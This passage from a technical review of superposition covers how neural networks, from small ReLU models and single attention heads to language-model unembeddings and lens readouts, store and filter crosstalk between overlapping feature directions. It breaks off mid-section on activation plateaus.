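| Task | Any sparse circuit with m two-input gates per layer | Any list of m′ ANDs of two features |
| Filter | Rounds neurons to whole numbers after each computing layer | Turns low values into 0 and values near 1 into 1 |
| Accuracy | Small error, on all but a negligible fraction of inputs | Exact on every permitted input |
| Width | About m^(2/3)k², up to logarithmic factors | About √m′ log m′ |
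| Depth | Two layers per circuit layer | A constant number of layers per list |
| Active features | k, in every layer of the circuit | At most 2; more multiply the width by about k2ᵏ log m |

The restriction in the last row is serious for the exact construction, because k2ᵏ is already 10,240 with 10 active features. Both constructions also assume on/off features, so neither covers a feature whose strength matters.

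Neither result shows that training finds such weights. Adler and Shavit cite later work that found output channels in small networks trained by gradient descent. For language models, Hänni and colleagues describe perturbation tests on GPT-2 as weak evidence of error correction.

### Storing features and computing them

Filtering lets a network compute with superposed features, but computing still takes far more width than storage. Adler and Shavit show this with a counting argument. Suppose a network can be made to rearrange m features into any order by changing its parameters. There are m! orders, and each needs different parameters, so the parameters must hold at least log₂(m!) bits, or roughly m log₂ m. If the network has a fixed number of square weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per parameter, its width must therefore be at least on the order of √(m log m). The bound for lists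 of ANDs has the same form, and both bounds still hold if the network errs on a fixed fraction, below half, of the relevant inputs.

If the number of active features is fixed, storing the same features requires a width only on the order of log m. The table compares storing and computing for one active feature. The storage figures use the construction by Garg and colleagues with an error tolerance of 0.5, and the computing figures assume a single square matrix with 8 bits per parameter.

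| Features | Width sufficient for storing them | Width necessary for rearranging them in any order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 221 | 1,520 |
| 1 trillion | 442 | 2.2 million |

Squaring the number of features doubles the width needed to store them but increases the width needed to compute them more than a thousandfold. Adler and Shavit conclude that a network with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features in tasks of this kind, and that a network's parameter count is a good guide to how many features it computes.

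The bound applies to networks that must be able to carry out any task in a large family. Shi and colleagues stress that it doesn't apply to one particular function. The layer that computes *all* pairwise ANDs can therefore be narrower than the bound would require, because this is a single task and the parameters don't have to encode which pairs to use.

### What attention can filter

Attention's nonlinear step, the softmax, acts on a head's scores for different positions. Suppose the scores for two positions are 5 and 0, which gives the first a weight of 0.993. If crosstalk narrows the gap from 5 to 3, the weight only falls to 0.953. But if the true gap were 1, the same change of 2 would reverse the order, and the head would mostly fetch the wrong position's contents.

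The softmax doesn't remove crosstalk from the value vectors, because the attention weight scales signal and crosstalk equally. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) describes this as one of two gaps in standard attention. The other is that the weights must sum to 1, so a head must always put weight on some position.

Averaging over positions reduces crosstalk without weakening the signal when all the positions carry the same feature. If 16 positions carry a feature at value 1, each with independent crosstalk of 0.2, an equally weighted average keeps the signal at 1 and reduces the crosstalk to 0.05. If only one of them carries the feature, the same average reduces the signal to 0.06, barely above the crosstalk.

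Wang tested whether a nonlinear step on the value path helps in models with 10 million to 350 million parameters. A gate multiplied each value vector by a number between 0 and 1 that depended on the vector itself. Because a gate could also help by letting a head read nothing, Wang first gave each head an extra, empty position to attend to. In the smallest models, adding a gate changed the validation loss by between −0.004 and +0.001, depending on the type of gate. In the largest, it lowered the loss by 0.008 to 0.009, with standard errors of 0.003 to 0.004 over three training runs. The gain is small, and a lower loss doesn't by itself show that the gates were removing crosstalk. In separate tests, gates gave some protection against interference that Wang injected into the value vectors.

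Even these gates multiply a whole value vector by one number. They can suppress a vector that is mostly crosstalk, but if the vector also holds a feature the head needs, they scale the feature and the crosstalk equally. Separating the two takes a nonlinear step that acts on individual readouts, such as the activation function of a later MLP.

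## Small networks trained with and without a nonlinearity

Small networks can show whether training finds weights that filter crosstalk, because researchers who choose the inputs know the true value of every feature.

### One ReLU at the output

Elhage and colleagues trained two kinds of network that differ only in the last step. Both multiply a list of m feature values by a matrix to get d numbers. They then take the dot product of those d numbers with each feature's representation direction and add a constant to each of the m results. The linear network outputs these results directly, while the other applies a ReLU to each one first. Every feature was 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The loss was squared error, with weights that fell by 30% from each feature to the next.

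With 20 features and 5 dimensions, the linear network stored only the 5 most important features, at right angles to each other. Those 5 carry 83% of the total importance, so 17% of the weighted variance stayed unexplained. Sparsity does not change the best linear solution, as the proof for linear paths implies. The ReLU network found the same solution when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more than 5 of them along overlapping directions. The less important features shared dimensions first, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and the most important ones did so as sparsity increased further. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions, where importance fell by 10% per feature, showed essentially the same pattern.

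Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent two features in one dimension, with ten networks at each combination of sparsity and relative importance. The networks either dropped a feature or stored the two as opposites, with a sharp boundary between these outcomes. The boundary's position can be found with a short calculation. Storing the features as opposites causes errors only when both are active, and each estimate is then off by the smaller of the two values. If the features matter equally, storing both gives a lower error than dropping one whenever each is active on less than 4/7 of inputs, or 57%. If the second feature matters only a tenth as much, the limit falls to 16%.

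Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. The number of stored features stayed near 60 over a wide range of sparsity, because the networks stored features in opposite pairs, with two features per dimension. Sparser features led to tighter arrangements such as pentagons, which use two fifths of a dimension per feature. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this geometry is specific to their toy networks.

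The filtering is vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Elhage and colleagues changed the inputs by up to 10% of their average length, in whichever direction did the most harm. As superposition formed, networks became more than three times as vulnerable to these changes, and the vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. The attack adds small amounts of many features at once, which rarely happens in sparse training inputs, and the many small overlaps add up in one readout.

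### Correlated features and linear superposition

Those experiments used independent features, whereas the words in a text are correlated. Elhage and colleagues ran a preliminary test of correlation using six features in three pairs whose members were always active together. When the features were sparse, the six directions formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair next to each other. As the features became denser, each pair merged into a single direction, its principal component, and the network no longer represented the difference between the two members.

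Prieto and colleagues studied richer correlations, including in an experiment with 12 on/off features that behave like the months of the year. For each sample, a random point is chosen on a circle, and months closer to that point are more likely to be active. A linear autoencoder with few dimensions arranged the 12 feature directions in a circle, matching the principal components of such data. An autoencoder with a ReLU at the output also arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than 6 dimensions. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The switch probably occurs at 6 because each pair needs its own dimension and 12 features make 6 pairs. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own dimension.

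Prieto and colleagues' main experiment used 10,000 common words and text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each of about 1.8 million samples covers a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. The autoencoders have the same form as those of Elhage and colleagues. In a ReLU autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions, the months again lay on a circle, and words such as "Christmas" and "summer" lined up with the months they occur with. Prieto and colleagues then fitted a linear decoder to the 1,000 dimensions. It explained 98% of the variance of the months even though no two of their directions were orthogonal, so the months are in linear superposition.

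The readout of other words depends on their context. For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, the autoencoder explained more than half of the variance on real text. But it barely reconstructed any of these words when that word was the only active feature, so most of the signal came from crosstalk with other words. In 81% of the validation samples that contain "Beatles", the other words brought its readout closer to the correct value of 1.

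A ReLU is still useful here because related words also occur without the target. For "Christmas" alone, the autoencoder's output was only about 0.2. The table illustrates why, using invented weights that reproduce this figure. "Christmas" contributes 0.6, the December context contributes 0.4, and the bias is −0.4.

| Passage contains | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
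| Neither | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| December context only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Christmas" only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

Without the ReLU, this readout would be wrong by 0.4 on the great majority of passages, which have neither the word "Christmas" nor a December context. Raising the bias to 0 would correct those passages but would give an output of 0.4 for "Christmas" in every December passage that lacks the word. With the ReLU, the output is exact for both kinds of passage, but it is weak when "Christmas" appears in an unusual context.

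A tight bottleneck is one of two conditions that favour using correlations over filtering. When there are far fewer dimensions than features, the features overlap too much for a ReLU to filter well, so storing the shared patterns in the data works best. In the text experiment, words with related meanings formed distinct clusters at 200 dimensions and weaker ones at 800.

The other condition is weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Filtering needs a direction of length about 1 for each stored feature, because a shorter one would weaken the feature's signal. The squared weights therefore sum to about m when m features are stored. For a projection onto d principal components, they sum to exactly d, however many features share those components. With 12 features in 6 dimensions, the sums are about 12 for filtering and 6 for the projection. When Prieto and colleagues added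 weight decay at 800 dimensions, the clusters came back. Longer blocks of text also favoured the linear solution, because they strengthen the correlations between words.

Clusters and circles are indirect evidence, however. Prieto and colleagues found that even words the autoencoder reconstructed badly fell into sensible clusters, so a meaningful position doesn't imply an accurate readout. Circles also appear in networks trained to add numbers on a clock face, even though the inputs are uncorrelated. The calculation needs sines and cosines, which these networks store as ordinary linear quantities.

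Whether linear superposition refutes the claim that superposition needs a nonlinear reader depends partly on the definition of superposition. Elhage and colleagues wrote that superposition "simply means that there are more features than dimensions", and their argument against it in linear networks assumed uncorrelated features. For correlated features, the same theory predicts the principal components, which is what the linear autoencoders learned. If 10,000 words varied in only 800 independent ways, a linear network that recovered them all from 800 dimensions would store only 800 independent quantities. This counts as superposition if the features are the words, but not if they are the independent quantities.

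Prieto and colleagues' definition is also wider in that the recovered features don't have to outnumber the dimensions. The 12 months qualify even in a space of 1,000 dimensions. As long as their 12 directions are linearly independent, readouts can remove all crosstalk among them, as with "cat" and "happy".

The counts for the whole vocabulary are more informative. In an autoencoder with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues counted a word as recovered at a score of 0.5, a much laxer standard than the 98% for the months. A linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, and 4,073 others were recoverable only with a nonlinear decoder. A linear network could have stored 800 words perfectly by giving each its own dimension, so correlation did not let the linear decoder recover more words than there were dimensions. The nonlinear decoder recovered several times as many words as dimensions.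 The experiment refutes the idea that crosstalk is always noise, but it supports the view that storing many more features than dimensions requires a nonlinear readout.

Prieto and colleagues also trained a small transformer to list the words that had appeared so far in a text, and found similar clusters and a circle of months. That task closely resembles the one the autoencoders were trained on, so the result is only weak evidence about models that predict the next token.

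### 100 ReLUs from 50 neurons

Correlation also explained a puzzling result about computation. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) built a network to test a method for splitting a network's weights into parts. The network had 100 inputs between −1 and 1, most of them 0 on any one sample, and only 50 ReLU neurons. For each input x, it had to output x + ReLU(x). A fixed random matrix wrote the inputs into a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions. The neurons read from the stream and added their output to it, and the transpose of the random matrix read out the results. The residual path supplied the x, so the neurons only had to compute ReLU(x).

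The obvious solution gives each of the 50 neurons one input and ignores the other 50 inputs. The square of ReLU(x) averages 1/6 for an active input, and this solution leaves out half of the functions, so its loss per active feature is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network reached a loss of about 0.06 and treated all 100 inputs alike, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons.

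In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) traced the gain to the residual path. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, so reading x back through the transpose adds a little of every other active input. The neurons must therefore produce ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a 100-by-100 matrix that cancels this linear crosstalk.

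To separate the jobs, Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain one-layer network directly on ReLU(x) + Mx, choosing M themselves. The network's loss was below 0.083 when M was like the original one or held random numbers of similar size, but not when M was 0. As M's entries grew, the loss at first fell almost in proportion to their size, then rose again when they became large. Braun and colleagues had suspected that the residual path only helped training. To check this, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with M and then continued training with M = 0. The loss immediately rose to 0.083 or above.

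A rough calculation for a single active input shows how adding Mx to the target output can lower the loss. If the input is positive, the correct output is (I + M)x, where I is the identity matrix, and 50 neurons can supply a matrix of rank at most 50. Without M, all 100 directions are equally strong and the network loses half of them. M strengthens about half of the directions and weakens the other half, so the network can keep the strong ones. This reduces the loss on positive inputs from 0.083 to about 0.047. If the input is negative, the correct output is Mx, and outputting nothing adds 0.017 to the loss. The total is 0.064, close to the observed value. The same calculation gives the lowest loss when M's entries are typically about 0.03, which is also near the best size in the experiments.

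ReLU neurons can't reproduce every matrix of rank 50, so this is an idealisation. But it fits the finding that the trained neurons' input and output weights lay mostly in the 50-dimensional space spanned by M's eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues, the directions that M strengthens. Bhagat and colleagues also built weights by factorising the matrix directly, without training, and these beat 0.083 too, though by less. They say they have not fully worked out the trained network. The basic reason for the gain is still the same as in linear superposition, which is that M makes the correct outputs correlated, and the limit of d/m applies only to uncorrelated outputs.

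In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim returned to the task. (Heimersheim is an author of all three papers, so the dispute is largely researchers checking their own results.) They removed the residual path, which makes M zero, and replaced squared error with the fourth power of the error. The network then handled all 100 inputs about equally well instead of half of them perfectly. Its loss was 28 times lower than the obvious solution's.

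They also found out how it works. Each input activates its own small set of neurons, which they call its codeword:

1. The input weights fall into two groups, one near 0.34 and one near −0.02. The large ones connect each input to between 5 and 7 of the 50 neurons.
2. Each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 inputs. Any two codewords share about half a neuron on average.
3. The ReLU removes the small negative values and blocks inputs that are themselves negative.
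4. A linear decoder reads each output mostly from the neurons in its codeword. It is almost the same as the encoder's pseudoinverse, the standard least-squares way to undo a matrix.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one input produced and placed them on another input's codeword. In every case, the decoder's largest output was the one for the second input. They also rebuilt the network from its list of codewords and only three numbers: one value for the large input weights, one for the small ones and a scale for the decoder. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times the original's. Hand-designed codewords did equally well if the overlaps between them were small and even.

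Because the decoder is linear, crosstalk remains in the outputs. The network reduces it by shrinking every output to about 0.81 of the correct value, but the decoder's rank limits how far it can fall. When one input is 1, the squared leaks onto the other 99 outputs add up to at least 0.66, and the shrinkage adds 0.04. The shared code therefore has a higher total squared error than the obvious solution, which averages 0.5. The published comparison of squared errors makes the shared code look far better because it counts only the samples in which the feature in question is positive, which leaves out the leaks onto inactive features. When errors are raised to the fourth power instead of squared, 99 leaks of about 0.08 add very little.

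The network computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, but only approximately. The approximation is useful only if the next step can tolerate or remove many small errors, and this network has no next step. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found signs of the same solution with 1,000 inputs and 500 neurons, and they leave deeper networks as an open question.

### What the loss does to linear readouts

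In a larger experiment, Borobia and colleagues measured how the choice of loss affects readout. They trained 400 small networks on tasks of this kind, varying the width, the number of features and the sparsity. For comparison, they included untrained random directions.

The table shows two measures for networks with twice as many features as neurons. The first is the crosstalk that remains with the best linear readouts, divided by the minimum crosstalk that any arrangement of directions allows. The second is the frontier, the limit from the section on linear paths on how many features can be active before a threshold on any linear score fails for the worst feature. A frontier of 4.5 means that up to 4 features can be active without this failure.

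| Neurons | Crosstalk: squared error | Crosstalk: fourth power | Crosstalk: untrained | Frontier: squared error | Frontier: fourth power | Frontier: untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18.6 | 1.0006 | 1.019 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 25.0 | 1.0003 | 1.010 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| 200 | 29.9 | 1.0002 | 1.005 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 400 | 32.3 | 1.0001 | 1.003 | 1.1 | 10.5 | 8.9 |

Networks trained with squared error are almost useless for reading out all the features linearly. Borobia and colleagues attribute this to the lengths of the directions, because a feature with a very short direction is easily approximated by a mixture of others. This would be expected if squared error makes a network barely store half of its features, and the large crosstalk values would then come from amplifying those weak signals.

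Untrained random directions provide a baseline for the fourth-power results. They already come within 2% of the minimum crosstalk, so being close to that minimum doesn't show that a network has learned anything. Training raises the frontier by between one and two active features. As a percentage of the untrained frontier, this gain falls from 42% at width 50 to 18% at width 400. Every network was trained for 50,000 steps, so the widest ones may need more training.

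Borobia and colleagues located the source of the advantage in a further experiment that froze the random directions and trained only the readout. The frontier stayed about where it was for untrained networks because it depends only on the representation directions. The trained readout let through nearly twice as much crosstalk as the best linear one but had less than a quarter of the training loss. This conflict between low crosstalk and low loss disappeared when the directions and readout were trained together. The readout then came within 3% of the minimum crosstalk and had an even larger advantage in training loss.

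Borobia and colleagues also compared each network's own readout, followed by a threshold, with linear readouts that they fitted to the same activations. With untrained directions, the fitted readouts tolerated 1 to 2.6 more active features than the network's own, depending on the width. With directions trained on the fourth power, the two mostly tied at small widths, but at width 400 the network's own readout tolerated 2 more. The network's own readout is also linear, so the fitted readouts did worse there because the fitting procedure failed to find an available linear readout, not because linear readouts are too weak.

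Raising the number of features per neuron from two to four lowered the frontier from 6.0 to 4.3 at width 100 and from 8.0 to 5.6 at width 200. All of these figures describe the worst feature and the worst combination, so they understate how well readouts work on typical inputs. The networks trained on graded inputs, while the frontier assumes features that are either on or off.

### An attention head with too many features

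In all of these networks, a nonlinear step acts on individual readouts or neurons. An attention head has no such step between its value vectors and its output. In September 2026, Wang built a task to measure how much the lack of this step hurts performance when the value vectors are in superposition.

The network has one attention head with 64 dimensions and no MLP or normalisation. Wang gave it 64, 128, 256 or 512 features, which is one, two, four or eight per dimension. The feature directions are exactly orthogonal when there are 64 features and random otherwise. Each input is a sequence of 64 items, each carrying one feature. Sixteen features are relevant, and each item has a 15% chance of carrying one of them. The task is to identify which relevant features occurred, using a linear readout of the head's output.

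Crucially, each item's key is a random tag that carries no information about its feature, so the head cannot attend selectively to the relevant items. It has to mix about 10 relevant items with about 54 irrelevant ones. If it weights them equally, the 54 irrelevant directions typically add up to about √(54/64), or 0.92, along any relevant direction, compared with 1 from a relevant item. With 128 features, a well-chosen readout can still avoid part of this crosstalk, but it has much less room to do so with 512.

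The head's error rose rapidly with the number of features per dimension. Giving it an extra, empty position to attend to made no difference, because the trouble was not a lack of anything to read. Wang then added a norm gate, which multiplies each value vector v by

1/(1 + exp(−8(|v|/8 − τ)))

where |v| is the vector's length, the 8 under it is the square root of 64, and τ is a learned threshold. Vectors well above the threshold pass almost unchanged, while the gate shrinks those below it. With this gate, the error came close to that of a head for which Wang had deleted every irrelevant item in advance.

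Every feature direction has length 1, so the gate works only if the value matrix first makes the relevant features longer than the others. It can do this by keeping the 16-dimensional space that the relevant directions span and discarding the rest. A relevant item then keeps its full length, while an irrelevant item in a random direction keeps about half. A threshold on length can remove that remaining half, which no matrix could do without damaging the relevant features. With 64 orthogonal features, the irrelevant items would shrink to zero and the gate would be unnecessary.

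When Wang instead let the keys encode each item's content, the head attended almost entirely to relevant items, and the gate brought no benefit because the softmax had already done the filtering. The task is also as favourable as possible to the gate, since each item carries one feature and is either wanted or not, whereas a token in a language model has many features active at once.

A test on a language model with 124 million parameters shows another limit of judging a vector by its length. Wang took the shortest quarter of each head's value vectors and added noise made from value vectors of unrelated text. When the noise was 0.4 times the head's median vector length, the loss rose by 0.11 without a gate and 0.04 with the norm gate. At 0.8 times that length, the loss rose by 2.6 without a gate and 4.4 with it, because the stronger noise made the vectors long enough to pass the gate's threshold.

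## Crosstalk in the linear parts of trained language models

The experiments on small networks compared each readout with a known feature value. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a trained language model, so researchers use tokens, directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, or directions computed from contrasting prompts as stand-ins. The unembedding is the easiest part to examine because each of its rows is a readout direction for a known token.

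### The final softmax as a filter

A language model's vocabulary is much larger than its residual stream is wide. Qwen2-0.5B, one of the models in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024), has 151,936 tokens and 896 dimensions, or about 170 tokens per dimension. Its logits can therefore vary in only 896 independent directions. This can prevent a token from ever being the top prediction. If the token's row in the unembedding matrix is a weighted average of other tokens' rows, its logit is the same weighted average of their logits, so it can never be the highest. The softmax doesn't change this because it preserves the order of the logits.

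The softmax removes some crosstalk. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, and tokens with very low logits get negligible probability. Whether the remaining crosstalk matters depends on how many tokens it affects.

Suppose the correct next token has a logit of 12 and 50,000 other tokens would each have a logit of 0 without crosstalk. The correct token then has a probability of 76%, and each wrong one has about 5 in a million. If crosstalk raises a single wrong logit by 2, that token's probability rises to 35 in a million, which makes no practical difference. But if every wrong logit has random crosstalk with a standard deviation of 2, the correct token's probability falls to 31%.

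| Standard deviation of crosstalk on wrong logits | Probability of correct token, logit 12 | Probability of correct token, logit 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 99.99% |
| 1 | 66% | 99.98% |
| 2 | 31% | 99.92% |

The errors add up because, under the exponential function, a positive error raises a token's share by more than an equal negative error lowers it. Raising a logit by 2 multiplies the token's share by 7.4, while lowering it by 2 can remove at most the share it had. A logit of 20 puts the correct token so far ahead that even 50,000 such errors hardly matter.

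The damage from crosstalk also depends on how the model picks its next token. At a standard deviation of 2, the largest of the 50,000 errors is typically about 8.5, well below the correct token's logit of 12. A model that always picks the most likely token therefore makes no mistake, while one that samples from the probabilities picks a wrong token more than two thirds of the time. The softmax doesn't protect against crosstalk when a wrong token's logit is already close to the correct token's. If the wrong token's logit is 11, crosstalk of 1 makes the two equally likely.

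### Overlap, width and loss

The crosstalk in this example shrinks as the model's width, d, grows. If the stream points along the correct token's row and gives that token a logit of 12, a token with a random row of the same length gets a logit of about 12/√d in magnitude. With 50,000 such tokens, crosstalk adds 0.074 to the prediction loss at a width of 256, 0.035 at 512 and 0.017 at 1,024, roughly halving each time the width doubles.

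*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) derives the same dependence by approximating the exponential of each small logit x as 1 + x + x²/2. The x terms partly cancel. The remainder comes mostly from tokens that can follow the same text, such as "cats" and "dogs" after "I like", and should depend little on width. The x² terms are all positive, so they add up, and their average is proportional to 1/d.

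Liu and colleagues then measured the unembeddings of four model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), from roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They scaled every row to length 1 and calculated the overlap of every pair. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/d, though the data were too noisy for them to fit a line. Random directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/d, so this result doesn't show that training found a special arrangement. Before scaling, no row had a length near zero, so Liu and colleagues concluded that the models represent every token and are in strong superposition.

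For the loss, they evaluated the models on four text datasets and fitted the formula

loss = C/d^α + constant

with the same C and α for all models and a separate constant for each combination of model family and dataset. The fitted exponent α was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the value of 1 that the overlap argument predicts. A calculation from published results for the Chinchilla models gave 0.88 ± 0.06.

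Experiments with small ReLU autoencoders helped interpret the exponent. When these networks stored all 10,240 features, the loss fell with an exponent between 0.89 and 1.01 for three very different distributions of feature frequency. When they stored only the most common features, how the loss fell depended on the distribution.

The fit to language models is weaker evidence than its small error margin suggests. Wider models in these families are usually also deeper, and a fit to width alone cannot separate the effects of width and depth. Liu and colleagues assume that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate, but they don't know its formula. They also treat tokens as the features, so the overlaps they measure describe the last matrix, not the features that earlier layers use. The exponent is consistent with crosstalk in the unembedding causing the loss to fall with width, but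 other causes could produce a similar exponent.

They did not study why language models give every token its own direction, but they suggest the softmax may be one reason. A token with a row of zeros would always have a logit of 0. A nonzero row can overlap negatively with the others, which gives a rare token a negative logit on most inputs. In the example above, lowering all the wrong logits from 0 to −2 would raise the correct token's probability from 76% to 96%.

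### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream of an earlier layer to get a next-token prediction from that layer. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 and found that in GPT-2 these predictions converge fairly steadily on the final one. The method is popular because it needs no training, but its readout directions were trained on the final layer's residual stream, not on those of earlier layers.

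In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out that using the logit lens amounts to zeroing out everything later layers add. This can mislead in several ways, which are easiest to see if we ignore normalisation and give every row length 1.

- **Crosstalk.** After layer 10, the stream contains the feature "this sentence is a question" with value 6. A head in layer 12 will use it, and another component will then delete it. If its direction overlaps by 0.3 with the row for "Why", the lens adds 1.8 to that token's logit, although none of this reaches the output.
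- **Change of basis.** Layer 10 represents "the text is in French" along one direction, and an MLP in layer 15 rewrites it along another, which the row for "le" can read. At layer 10, the lens gives "le" no credit for the French feature, although the stream contains it.
- **Constant shifts.** If later layers add 3 to the logit of "the" on every prompt, the lens is too low by 3 every time.

Belrose and colleagues found large errors in practice when they compared the average probability the lens gives each token with the average the model gives. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token. They also found that the stream's directions of greatest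 variance drift steadily from layer to layer and often change sharply at the last one.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, multiplies the stream at each layer by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector before the usual normalisation and unembedding. They train both to make the result match the model's final prediction. The matrix corrects a change of basis, and the vector corrects constant shifts. For every model they tested, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens. Directions that strongly affected its output also tended to strongly affect the model's own output.

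Apart from normalisation, the tuned lens is still a linear readout. Its matrix gives each token a new readout direction at each layer, which can avoid some crosstalk, but the matrix cannot filter the readings the way an activation function can.

Because the tuned lens is trained on the model's final prediction, it may also show an answer before the model has retrieved it. In a prompt about the capital of France, for example, features for "France" and "capital" may be enough for the lens to predict "Paris" several layers early. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the general criticism that the tuned lens is designed to show what the model will probably predict, not what it is computing. The review also cites evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does. The logit lens can miss them too, because information that later layers rely on may never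 appear as a top-ranked token (*PatchLens*, 2026).

### Intended weights and interference weights

A layer affects the logits through the residual stream by a set of virtual weights. Some of these weights exist only because features share dimensions, and Olah and colleagues call those interference weights. Much of their thinking about interference weights came from *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer transformer, which used a sparse autoencoder to find features in the MLP's output. The path from that output to the logits is linear apart from normalisation, so multiplying it out gives each feature one logit weight per token. A feature for Hebrew text should raise the logits of Hebrew characters, but it also has many weights to unrelated tokens.

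To study crosstalk with known features, Olah and colleagues trained a small ReLU autoencoder with 100 features in 20 dimensions, where each feature was active on 2% of inputs. Its 10,000 virtual weights connect every input feature to every output feature, but the task requires only the 100 that connect a feature to itself. Because the matrix of virtual weights has rank at most 20, the other 9,900 must have a root-mean-square size of at least 0.20 if every feature is read out at its correct strength.

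There are at least two ways to define interference weights. The first is by the difference between the observed weight and the ideal weight the network would have if features did not have to share dimensions. The second is by how the loss changes when a weight is removed, so a weight is intended if removing it makes the network worse. These definitions can give different results. For example, superposition may shrink a useful connection, and that reduction is interference under the first definition even though the weight is intended.

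Training a second network from a different random start clearly separates the intended weights from the interference weights. The intended weights are strongly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one are unrelated to those in the other. *Towards Monosemanticity* had earlier found a similar pattern between two language models. The similarity supports the interpretation that many of the unexplained logit weights in those models are interference. This evidence is indirect because nobody knows the ideal weights of a language model.

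In this first toy model, intended weights are also larger than interference weights, so a cut-off on size would separate them. Separating them is harder in real models. For a feature that detects base64, a way of writing binary data as text, the intended and interference logit weights overlap in size. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap in a second toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a less regular set of connections to learn. The overlap appeared only when they stopped training early.

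Correlations between features also affect the size of interference weights. In another experiment, features came in two sets of 100, and features from different sets were never active together. The weights between the sets varied more than those within a set and included very large negative ones. This is probably because a negative weight between features that never occur together is harmless. Whenever the weight has an effect, the target feature is absent, and the ReLU sets the negative reading to zero. Large interference weights can therefore have little effect on typical inputs, but they could still matter on unusual ones. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that such weights are one cause of adversarial examples.

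Both definitions take too much compute to apply to large models, since 10 million features have 100 trillion pairs. Olah and colleagues therefore tried measures that need less compute, such as the size of a weight, its average effect and how often it has any effect. These worked better at finding the weights that matter most for the loss than at finding every intended weight.

They call all of this work preliminary, express low confidence throughout, and ask readers to treat it like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. They think safety research can probably ignore interference weights for many purposes, but they are not fully convinced.

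### The geometry of 40 decoder matrices

Logit weights depend on features that have already been extracted. Borobia and colleagues examined the directions themselves in 40 public matrices. Twenty-four were decoders of sparse autoencoders, whose columns are estimates of a model's representation directions. The other 16 were MLP output matrices from LFM2.5-350M, a model that combines attention with convolutions. The spaces had between 576 and 4,096 dimensions, with 4.5 to 85 directions per dimension.

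They scaled every direction to length 1 and calculated the same crosstalk score as for their small networks. The lowest possible score, 1, means that every feature has the same leverage. Random directions in matrices of the same shape scored between 1.0000 and 1.0005, while all 40 released matrices scored higher, between 1.0055 and 1.2018.

The differences are consistent but small. Layer 17 of Qwen3-8B has the highest score, and its autoencoder has 16 directions per dimension in 4,096 dimensions. The lowest possible root-mean-square crosstalk between two features there is 0.0151, and the trained directions reach 0.0166. On average, a linear readout of the autoencoder's features therefore has only about 10% more crosstalk than it would with random directions. The last layer of the same model scores 1.0178. Across all the models, depth affected the score far more than the number of directions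 did.

The released matrices differ more from random directions in the worst case. Borobia and colleagues calculated how many features must be active before every threshold on a linear score is certain to fail for at least one feature. The released matrices reached that point with 13 to 45 active features, between 4 and 40 fewer than random directions of the same shape. A few features with low leverage cause this, and the result doesn't imply that typical features fail on typical text.

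Fitting a sparse autoencoder might itself produce uneven directions, whatever the model has learned. Comparing two sets of autoencoders can test this. EleutherAI, a research group, trained one set on SmolLM2-135M and the other on a randomly initialised copy, using the same data and method. Across all ten layers, the autoencoders for the untrained copy scored between 1.0038 and 1.0065, while those for the trained model scored at least 1.0105. The extra crosstalk therefore seems to reflect what the model learned, although this evidence comes from a single model.

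Correlated features are one possible explanation. In the word autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues, words that occurred together had overlapping directions, and this crosstalk often improved the readout. The score of Borobia and colleagues counts all overlap as harmful because it uses only the directions, not data on which features occur together. For the same reason, it includes "dead" directions that the autoencoder never uses, so changing them would alter the score without affecting what the autoencoder does. Any mistakes in the autoencoder's directions also affect the score, and nobody has shown that these directions are the model's actual features.

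### Activation plateaus

All the measurements so far concern crosstalk in linear parts. If later layers filter it out, small changes to the residual stream should have little effect on the output. In a linear network, the output would instead change in proportion to the change in the stream.

Janiak and colleagues tested this in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took two unrelated prompts, A and B. At A's last token, they replaced the stream after the first layer with mixtures that moved in 50 steps from A's activations to B's. They then measured how far the stream after the last layer moved from its original state.

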